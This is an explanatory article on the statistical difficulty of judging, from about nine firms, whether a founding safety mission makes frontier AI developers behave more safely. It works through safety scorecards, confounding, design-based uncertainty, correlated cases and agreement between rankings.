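# Small-sample inference about whether a safety mission changes how frontier AI developers behave

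## The firms, the safety mission and the effect in question

About ten companies, known as frontier developers, build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. At least two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, started out with the stated purpose of making the technology safe. The safety concerns range from a terrorist using a model to design a biological weapon to humans losing control of a system more capable than themselves. Researchers who study drugs or schools can compare thousands of cases, whereas those who study whether a founding purpose causes frontier developers to behave differently have only nine or ten companies, which also differ in many other ways.

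### Which firms count

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a convenient list of firms. It is a scorecard published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine firms against one set of criteria, using the American college scale, which runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

| Developer | Home | Overall score | Founding safety mission |
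|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, with a US parent | 2.01 (C) | Disputed |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | No |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | Disputed |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | No |

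Other lists of frontier developers run from about five names to a dozen, because there is no agreed definition of the frontier. The Future of Life Institute includes firms with the most capable current models and firms that used to have them and still invest in new ones. Its staff started from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of rival models, and then made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entry. DeepSeek stayed on the list for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten at the time. The list has grown from six firms in 2024 to nine. A list based only on current capability would leave out DeepSeek and probably Mistral, and might include only five firms, while a list of every company that trains large models from scratch would add companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Moonshot AI.

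It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a "firm". Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud are divisions of much larger companies. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, yet the institute describes Mistral as the top European AI company, so it evidently counts DeepMind as American because of its parent company. With only nine firms in the sample, adding or removing one can shift an average a good deal, which it would not do in a study of a thousand.

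### What a founding safety mission is

A safety-branded developer is one that gave reducing AI risk as a main reason for its founding. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clear cases, though OpenAI fits the definition a little less clearly than its reputation suggests.

In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company with no need to earn a return, and its founders wrote that the world would want a leading institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Most of the announcement is about benefit, and only part of one sentence is about how badly human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it wrongly. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted at the time in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders want AI spread as widely "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely". The 2018 charter states the commitment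 to safety much more plainly. OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make artificial general intelligence safe, and defined the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building such a system first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and start helping it.

The programmer Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, used the nonprofit's annual tax filings to trace how the wording has changed since. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to help the world build safe AI; by 2021 it meant to develop and deploy safe AI itself; in 2022 it added the word "safely" to its main aim; and in 2024 it cut the statement to one sentence that doesn't mention safety. That sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is almost word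 for word the mission sentence of the 2018 charter, which also contains the company's strongest safety pledge. Edits to a mission statement are therefore weak evidence that a firm has become more or less committed to safety, which is a reason to classify firms by why they were founded.

Anthropic's case is easier. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some of Nolan's sources also pointed to personal conflict between Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that a major reason it exists is that safety research has to be done on frontier models, since many of the worst problems may appear only in systems near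 human level.

The purpose also has legal form. Anthropic's 2021 incorporation papers, which Willison (2026) reproduces, commit it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly. In the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its stock market listing, Anthropic explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. So "the mission" includes what the founders believed, whom they could hire because of it, a legal duty, and a public image.

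Google DeepMind and xAI are harder to classify. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. But their stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Readers will call DeepMind safety-branded if they go by its founders' beliefs, but probably not if they go by that stated aim.

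Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 to understand the universe, and argued that an AI curious enough about the truth would be safe. He had co-chaired OpenAI at its start. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he presented himself in the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI as the defender of its original safety mission. But the experts who graded xAI for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. That finding should not decide whether xAI counts as a safety-branded developer. If poor conduct disqualifies a company, the remaining companies will behave well because of how they were selected, and comparing them with other developers can't show whether a safety mission affects conduct.

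### The effect and its missing half

The mission effect is the difference between a firm's conduct and what that firm would have done without its safety mission. Write Y(1) for a firm's conduct with the mission and Y(0) for the same firm's conduct without it:

mission effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

We can observe only Y(1), the outcome with a safety mission, for Anthropic and only Y(0), the outcome without one, for Meta. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this inability to observe both outcomes for the same subject the fundamental problem of causal inference. It applies to studies of every size. Large experiments get around it by randomly assigning many subjects to two groups and comparing the averages, but safety missions are not randomly assigned to AI companies.

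This example uses the index score as a rough measure of conduct. Anthropic scored 2.66, and the effect of its mission is the difference between that score and the one it would have received without the mission. If it would have scored about as well as Google DeepMind, the effect is 0.65 points, and if only as well as Meta, 1.34. If customers and lawmakers would have pushed it to publish the same policies and run the same tests anyway, the effect is zero. The published scores are equally consistent with all three possibilities.

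It is also not obvious what "without" should mean, and the effect depends on which meaning we choose. Anthropic without the legal clause and the trust, but with the same worried founders in charge, might behave much the same. If the founders had never been worried, they might not have left OpenAI, and there would be no Anthropic to compare. The more useful comparison is probably with a company that had similar talent, money and timing, but whose founders started it for ordinary commercial reasons.

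The effect also need not be positive, or the same for every kind of conduct. OpenAI argued in its charter that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it had to be at the cutting edge of capability, and Anthropic makes a similar case for working on frontier models. Such a mission might well make a company both more open about its tests and quicker to build the technology it considers dangerous.

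Safety-branded firms score higher than the rest on the July 2026 index, where Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places. This difference between firms is often mistaken for the mission effect, which is the difference a safety mission makes to a single firm's behavior.

The other claim is about whether a firm behaves well in absolute terms. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declaring that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accusing it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, led the effort. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, who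 sits on the seven-member panel whose grades put Anthropic first. The best mark on that index is a C+, and a person can consistently think one company the most careful of nine and still think it dangerous. Neither opinion settles whether a safety mission changes a firm's behavior, because a reckless company might have been more reckless without its mission, and a well-behaved one might only be obeying the law.

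### Confounders

The gap between the two groups of firms has two parts:

observed gap = average mission effect among the safety-branded firms + the gap that would have existed anyway

The second part comes from confounders, which are factors that go with having a safety mission and also affect conduct. Country is one example, since both clear cases of a safety-branded developer are American and three of the firms without a mission are Chinese. Chinese companies work under a different system of regulation and disclosure, and the Future of Life Institute itself says that their ratings largely reflect that environment. Some of the difference between Anthropic and DeepSeek would therefore remain even if neither had ever had a mission.

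Market position is the other obvious candidate, and it is harder to classify. A company with leading models and large revenues can afford safety researchers, and it attracts more scrutiny from journalists and governments. If Anthropic and OpenAI would have been leaders whatever their missions, market position is a confounder and a fair comparison has to adjust for it. If Anthropic became a leader partly because customers and recruits liked its mission, then its position is one of the ways the mission affects its behavior, and adjusting for it would hide part of the effect.

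A recent case shows how hard it is to tell whether a safety mission changes a company's behavior. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve the model's alignment, roughly how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One day's trading is weak evidence, but if investors do reward a delay, a company that cared only about profit might have delayed as well. However, investors may reward a delay only from a company whose brand is safety, in which case the mission would still be part of the explanation.

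### Three episodes that changed minds

Because there are so few firms, people rely heavily on episodes, meaning single dated events cited as evidence about a firm's conduct. Three of these episodes have led many people to reverse their overall verdict on whether safety-branded developers behave better because of their mission.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within five days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Some observers concluded that the mission had a real effect, since a board with a duty to humanity had used its power to remove a very successful chief executive. Others concluded that money and staff loyalty outweighed the mission the first time they conflicted with it.

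In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which it had set up less than a year before to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Critics saw this as a company abandoning its purpose once pursuing it required sacrifices. But the team's existence could also be evidence that the mission affected OpenAI's behavior, if an ordinary company would not have created such a team.

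The third episode is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had promised to hold back models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 weakened the promise to pause unilaterally. Many former supporters took this as proof that the mission weakens under competition, while defenders saw an honest update to a promise that no company could keep alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute's reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such pledges as well. Meta never had a safety mission, so the retreat by itself does little to distinguish firms with such a mission from those without one.

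### Who needs the answer

For a researcher with a job offer, the mission effect bears on whether a safety-branded employer would act on a warning that another employer would ignore. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it would not and advises people to treat Anthropic as a normal frontier lab. Even a large positive effect would not be enough to recommend the job, because a company can be more careful than it would otherwise have been and still speed up everybody else. Some safety researchers have told Nolan that Anthropic has pushed the whole industry closer to using AI models to build their own successors.

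Anthropic argues that it starts a "race to the top", in which a careful company that succeeds commercially forces its rivals to improve. If this strategy works, the rivals' scores rise and the gap between the groups shrinks, so a comparison of the groups could show no effect.

The backers who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 were in effect betting that a nonprofit mission would change what a leading AI company did. Investors now have to make a similar judgment about Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit duty could lead some of them to discount the stock, which makes sense only if they expect the duty to cost money at some point. A donor may hope that it does. Investors and donors also have to guess whether any effect the mission had in a small private company will last. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first.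 Will its IPO change that?* (2026), critics said the stock market listing would test the company's commitment.

Regulators have already had to take a position on whether safety missions matter. When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had won concessions to protect its charitable assets and predicted that "safety will be prioritized", according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Defending missions in charters and board composition is worth a regulator's time if missions change conduct. Otherwise, that effort is better spent on rules that bind Meta and xAI as tightly as Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He also wants lawmakers to require risk assessments and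 independent audits from frontier companies, regardless of their founders' intentions.

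## What ten firms are a sample of

Statisticians built most of their tools for samples. A pollster who interviews a thousand voters wants to know about millions of others, and the margin of error measures how far her results might be from those for all voters. But the July 2026 index covers nine of the ten or so companies that build frontier models, so it isn't obvious what a margin of error around its results would measure.

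In 1995, the sociologists Richard Berk, Bruce Western and Robert Weiss used the term "apparent populations" for such data sets, which seem to contain every case there is. Some researchers hold that an apparent population needs no statistical inference. Others say the uncertainty is about how the same cases would have turned out under different conditions, or treat the cases as a sample from a larger group that includes possible or future cases. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each suits a different question about the firms.

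### A complete list

On the July index, Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47 points and the other seven firms average 0.93, a gap of 1.54. If the question is only whether the two clearly safety-branded developers scored higher that month, these averages answer it without any statistical inference. *Much ado about p*, an article on cross-cultural data, argues that because there are fewer than 200 countries, inference "makes little sense" once a study covers nearly all of them. Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, gives the example of a presidential election with full turnout, where the result needs no margin of error because the votes cast determine who becomes president.

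Such a description applies only to the cases it covers, as Berk and Freedman (2001) point out in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*. The staff of a shelter for abused women can count how many current residents want a restraining order and plan for them. They learn nothing from that count about women in other shelters or those who will arrive next year. A company choosing an AI supplier in July 2026 is in much the same position as the staff. It needs to know about these firms now, and the scores describe them, barring grading errors.

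*Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research* (Western and Jackman, 1994), written for political scientists who compare countries, argues that anyone who sees no uncertainty in a complete data set is in effect claiming that history could not have gone differently. If the AI industry started over from 2015, few people who followed the five days in which OpenAI lost and regained its chief executive would expect the same nine scores. Kenneth Bollen made a simpler objection in a published reply to Berk, Western and Weiss. As *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis* (2014) reports it, a full list for one year still covers only one moment, because later years bring new data.

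### The same firms without the mission

For someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic, the question is whether the mission changed what the company does, and a complete list of scores can't answer it. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) explains why by distinguishing descriptive from causal quantities. We would know a descriptive quantity, such as the 1.54-point gap, exactly if we saw what happened to every unit. A causal quantity would still be uncertain, because it also depends on what would have happened under other conditions.

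Abadie and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty design-based, because it comes from which units received the treatment and would be there however many units the researcher observed. Write N₁ and N₀ for the numbers of observed firms with and without a mission, n₁ and n₀ for the numbers that exist, and S₁² and S₀² for the variances of the scores under the two conditions. The variance of the gap is then

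as a description: (S₁²/N₁)(1 − N₁/n₁) + (S₀²/N₀)(1 − N₀/n₀)

as an estimate of the average effect: S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀ − S_θ²/N

With a complete list, N₁ equals n₁ and N₀ equals n₀, so the descriptive variance is zero, but the causal variance doesn't shrink in the same way. In its last term, S_θ² is the variance of the effect from firm to firm and N is the total number of firms observed. This term has no good estimate because no firm can be observed both with and without a safety mission. Researchers usually leave it out, which overstates the uncertainty somewhat. For the July scores, the remaining terms give a standard error of about 0.29 points, which is small compared with the gap of 1.54. However, this estimate relies on the spread between only two safety-branded firms and assumes that missions were assigned to firms at random.

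*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Kline and Masten, 2025) uses a more cautious method, which starts from the range of effects consistent with the data. In its example, three of six units receive a treatment and every outcome lies between 0 and 1. The data alone then place the average effect anywhere from −1/6 to 5/6. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. The grading scale runs from 0 to 4.0, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have averaged somewhere in that range without their missions, and the average effect on the two lies between −1.53 and 2.47.

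To narrow such a range, Kline and Masten assume that the unseen average lies within some distance K of the comparison group's average. This puts the effect here at 1.54 plus or minus K. The effect is zero only if Anthropic and OpenAI would have averaged 2.47 without a mission, well above Google DeepMind's 2.01.

In a randomized experiment, researchers can use the known odds of assignment to estimate how large K is likely to be. Even then, ten units provide little certainty about the effect. In one of Kline and Masten's ten-unit applications, the 90 percent interval for the effect runs from about −6 to 22, and the method can guarantee only a 65 percent probability that the effect is not negative. AI companies' missions were not randomly assigned, so the choice of K is a matter of judgment.

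### Could the mission have fallen on other firms?

The gap between the averages measures the mission effect only if the two groups are exchangeable. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, call groups exchangeable if they would have the same outcomes whenever they had the same exposure. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that if members of two such groups had changed places, the results without the exposure would have looked similar on average. For AI developers, this means that the gap would have been about the same if Mistral and DeepSeek had had the safety mission instead of Anthropic and OpenAI. Estimating the effect on just the two safety-branded firms requires a weaker condition, which is that the other seven firms' average score matches what Anthropic and OpenAI would have averaged without their missions.

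Founders choose their missions, though, and whatever leads them to a safety mission may also affect how they would run any other company. Anthropic's founders came from a leading research laboratory. Had they started an ordinary software business, they might still have published more test results than most of their rivals. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Design-Based Uncertainty for Quasi-Experiments*, give the size of the resulting error:

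expected gap = average effect on the firms with a mission + (N/N₀)(N/N₁) × Cov(πᵢ, Yᵢ(0))

Here πᵢ is the chance that firm i would have a safety mission, and Yᵢ(0) is its score without one. If every firm has the same chance, the covariance is zero and the gap is right on average. If firms that would score well without a mission are more likely to have one, the gap is too large.

Suppose missions have no effect, so each firm would have received its July score with or without one. Suppose also that exactly two of the nine firms have missions, and that the chance of having one is one in two for each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one in twelve for each of the other six. Selection alone would then produce an expected gap of 0.84 points between firms with and without missions, more than half the gap in the index.

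Those chances are invented, but some of the real ones must have been close to zero. Meta began in 2004 as a social network, and Alibaba Cloud began as the computing arm of an online retailer. It is hard to imagine anyone founding either business to reduce the risks of AI. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* lists positivity among the assumptions for causal claims. Positivity means that every unit had some chance of ending up in either group, and these two firms seem to violate it. Leaving them out widens the gap slightly, to 1.60, so the gap does not come from including them.

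Assigning missions by lottery would have been of limited help with so few firms. Greenland and Robins point out that random assignment usually leaves some difference between the groups by chance, and that only large groups make a big difference unlikely. With two firms in one group, the lottery could easily have picked two that were going to be careful anyway.

### Firms that do not exist yet

A donor considering whether to back a new safety-branded developer wants to know about a firm outside the sample, and so does a regulator deciding whether to require safety missions in future charters. The usual way to draw inferences about such firms is to treat the observed firms as a random draw from a superpopulation, a larger set of firms that could have existed or may yet exist. Ordinary standard errors then apply.

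Alexander argues that an error margin can make sense even for data covering a whole population, if the researcher wants to say something about a wider group. For example, a registry may hold every case of a certain cancer in one country, and the researcher may want to use the share of patients who are women to estimate the share among future patients or in neighboring countries. But the researcher has to name that wider group and argue that the registry is typical of it. Alexander looked at 13 medical studies that reported error margins or significance tests for whole populations, and only two named any wider group to which the results might apply.

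Berk and Freedman are much harsher. They object that nobody can study the imaginary population or check that the data came from it at random, and conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". Western and Jackman add that a 90 percent interval describes how often the method would succeed over many repetitions of history, but history can't be repeated. They prefer to express uncertainty as degrees of belief, which don't require repetition. Alexander replies that a researcher who already has the complete data must still say what the beliefs are about.

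The critics have the stronger case for AI firms, mainly because the conditions under which OpenAI and Anthropic started will not return. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no product to sell. A safety-branded developer that reached the frontier now would have to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Because the law would require conduct that used to be voluntary, that conduct would show little about the new firm's mission. A donor can still learn something from the two older firms, but only by understanding why they behaved as they did, because a standard error would give false confidence.

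Further editions of the index don't enlarge the sample much either, since two editions covering nine firms still provide evidence about only nine firms. Western and Jackman found that adding years to a comparison of countries often brings little new information, because institutions change slowly within each country but differ a lot between countries.

### Nine firms, fewer independent observations

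In one respect, even nine is too high a count, because Anthropic's founders and Elon Musk of xAI had all been at OpenAI. Another OpenAI co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in 2024. That firm is not on the index, but it is one of the clearest cases of a safety-branded developer. Of the four indexed firms that anyone might call safety-branded, only Google DeepMind has no founder from OpenAI's early years.

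The missions are also connected, since Anthropic's was partly a reaction to how OpenAI was handling its own. If Meta had had the safety mission and OpenAI had not, Anthropic probably would not exist. Some ways of reassigning the safety-mission label among nine firms therefore describe histories that could never have happened.

When cases resemble one another, each new one adds less information. If every pair among n cases has the same correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent cases. The number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average is therefore

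effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between firms is r = 0.3, nine firms give about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Adding more firms would hardly help, since even a thousand with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 3.3. The 0.3 is illustrative, and nine firms are too few to estimate the real correlation with any confidence.

Dependence between cases can also make the usual standard error too small even when the dependence is hard to detect. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers who decide whether to report an offender by recalling a similar recent case. In a sample of 100 decisions, the true standard error was about 60 percent larger than the usual formula gave, although the correlation between one decision and the next was only about 0.12. An analyst would have trouble detecting a correlation that small in 100 cases, let alone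 in nine.

The formula for effective sample size applies to a single average, such as the mean score of the whole industry. It can mislead badly about the gap between two groups. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, worked this out for medical studies that run in several hospitals. They found that correlation multiplies the variance of the gap by roughly

1 + (S − 1)ρ

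where ρ is the correlation between patients in the same hospital and S measures how unevenly the two groups are spread over the hospitals. If each hospital has the same mix of both groups, S is below 1 and correlation makes the comparison more precise, because whatever the patients of a hospital have in common cancels out. If each hospital has patients from only one group, nothing cancels. In their made-up example of ten hospitals with ρ = 0.10, the factor ranged from 0.91 to 4.28 depending on the mix.

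Correlation between firms can make the gap between the average of two safety-branded firms and the average of seven others more or less certain. If every pair of firms has a correlation of 0.3 because all nine share the same pressures, the variance of the gap is 0.7 times what it would be for independent firms. If only firms in the same group are correlated, again at 0.3, the variance is 1.63 times as large as for independent firms. Anthropic's descent from OpenAI and the regulatory system shared by the three Chinese firms are both ties within a group, so they make the gap less certain, while changes in technology that affect every firm make it more certain. The effective sample size of 2.6 is for the average of all nine firms when every pair has a correlation of 0.3, so quoting it for the mission effect would be a mistake in either case.

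### When one firm's mission changes its rivals

Giving each firm only two possible scores, Y(1) and Y(0), assumes that its conduct doesn't depend on whether its rivals have missions. Statisticians call this kind of dependence interference. With nine firms there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign missions, and in principle every firm could behave differently under each. Exchangeable groups don't solve this, because interference comes from how firms affect one another after the missions are assigned.

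Interference between firms can also be benign, as when one imitates another's safety practices. Anthropic published the first framework for managing catastrophic risks from frontier models in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's. To the extent that rivals copied Anthropic, their frameworks are a result of its "race to the top", and the gap between Anthropic and its rivals understates its influence.

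Anthropic is not responsible for all eleven, however. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to its own work in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, four of Anthropic's eight rivals on the index had one: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of them would probably have written a framework anyway under pressure from governments, though perhaps later or in a different form. Anthropic was first, so it probably did not copy the others, but the timing is rather weak evidence that they copied it.

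Firms can also influence each other for the worse. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The revised policy also makes Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on its rivals', since Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

A race is the more worrying form. A new competitor may push everyone to release models sooner and test them less, and if that hurts all firms equally, the gap does not change. The invented scores below are for one safety-branded developer and one rival, and each would score 1.0 if neither had a mission.

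| Situation | Safety-branded developer | Rival | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mission | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mission affects only its own firm | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Rival copies much of the improvement | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Mission helps its own firm, but a race costs each firm 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Apart from the case with no mission, the gap is smallest where the mission does the most good. In the race, the gap is as large as if the mission had affected only its own firm, even though the average is lower than it would have been with no mission. Measuring how much such a firm helps or harms the whole field would require a comparison with an AI industry that had no safety-branded developers, and none exists.

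## What the published scorecards measure and how far they agree

The 1.54-point gap between the two safety-branded developers and the other seven comes from a single scorecard. If its grades measure something other than conduct, or if other graders would have ranked the firms differently, careful statistics on the scores won't reveal a mission effect. Other research groups have scored many of the same firms, and comparing the scorecards can show how much the result depends on who does the scoring.

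### How the July 2026 index works

Staff at the Future of Life Institute sorted 37 indicators into six domains. One indicator, for example, is whether outside experts can test a model before its release. Information Sharing has ten indicators, Current Harms nine and Risk Assessment six, while Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each. Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition, in December 2025. The two new ones, both in Current Harms, cover serious incidents and military use.

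The staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the firms' own publications, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed each firm a 35-question survey about things firms rarely publish, and five of the nine answered. The staff arranged everything in grading sheets, with notes on Chinese, European and American rules to help reviewers compare firms that work under different laws.

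The seven experts each graded the domains closest to their own field. They gave every firm a letter for each domain, judging it against a fixed standard and not against its rivals. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could treat governance as mainly a matter of corporate structure and another as mainly a matter of protecting whistleblowers. The last step was to average twice:

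domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

Since the domains count equally, the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
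|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
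| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The letter grades appear to round scores down, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C and a C+ starts at 2.3. An F can therefore cover any score below 0.7. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in the sixth, yet Z.ai finishes 0.01 ahead, so their order depends on score differences that the letters don't show.

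Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't compute how far the reviewers disagreed. A C might come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from an A, a C and an F. A harsh reviewer who graded all nine firms in a domain would have little effect on the ranking, because every firm would lose about the same amount. Disagreement about which firm is better would matter more, but the published comments give only indirect evidence of it. On risk assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the breadth of risks it covers, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment, but all three could have given similar grades.

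### Three other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks that followed the 2024 Seoul summit against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework receives between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, was third with 24, ahead of Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20).

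Anthropic's one-point lead depends on the researchers' decision to weight the four parts of the assessment equally. Anthropic scored 49 percent on governance and OpenAI scored 35, but without that part OpenAI would lead by 33 percent to 29. A second pair of researchers checked the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but it leaves no figure for how often two people would have agreed at the start.

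In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies. OpenAI scored 83.3 percent and Anthropic 80.0 percent. Two researchers first scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent.

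Two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. If each had said yes to about 53 percent of the items, the share in the final scores, chance alone would produce agreement on about 50 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

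The two scorers' kappa was 0.51, about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, though researchers who use kappa usually call 0.51 moderate. The scorers differed on 117 items, about seven per company, and all the authors then settled these by discussion. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single item, 25 to 24, so it's hard to conclude anything from their order.

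The third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness. It scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose, from the electricity used in training to the number of users. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's three editions, while the average was about 41. Five large American developers (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one.

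IBM has no founding safety mission. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that firms that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest and took the top three places. Ordinary commercial motives can evidently produce more disclosure than a safety mission has.

### Rank agreement

The four scorecards use different scales, so comparing the firms' rankings makes more sense than comparing their scores. The table leaves out Z.ai, which only the July index covers, and the smaller firms that appear on just one of the other scorecards. Google DeepMind's row uses Google's results where the researchers scored the parent company.

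| Developer | July index, Future of Life Institute | Safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues | White House promises, Wang and colleagues | Transparency, place out of 13, Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% | 5 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | – | 10 |
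| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | – | 12 (tied) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | – | 8 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | – | 11 |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 73.3% | – |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 66.7% | 6 |
| IBM | – | – | 53.3% | 1 |
| Nvidia | – | 16% | 50.0% | – |
| Cohere | – | 8% | 43.3% | – |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. For n firms without ties, where d is the difference between a firm's ranks on the two lists, the formula is

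ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The July index and the framework study both rank five of the same firms, and they differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Each of those two firms is off by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The same calculation for every pair of scorecards, with tied firms sharing an average rank, gives the following results.

| Pair of scorecards | Shared firms | Rank correlation |
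|---|---|---|
| July index and safety frameworks | 5 | 0.90 |
| Safety frameworks and White House promises | 8 | 0.86 |
| July index and White House promises | 4 | 0.80 |
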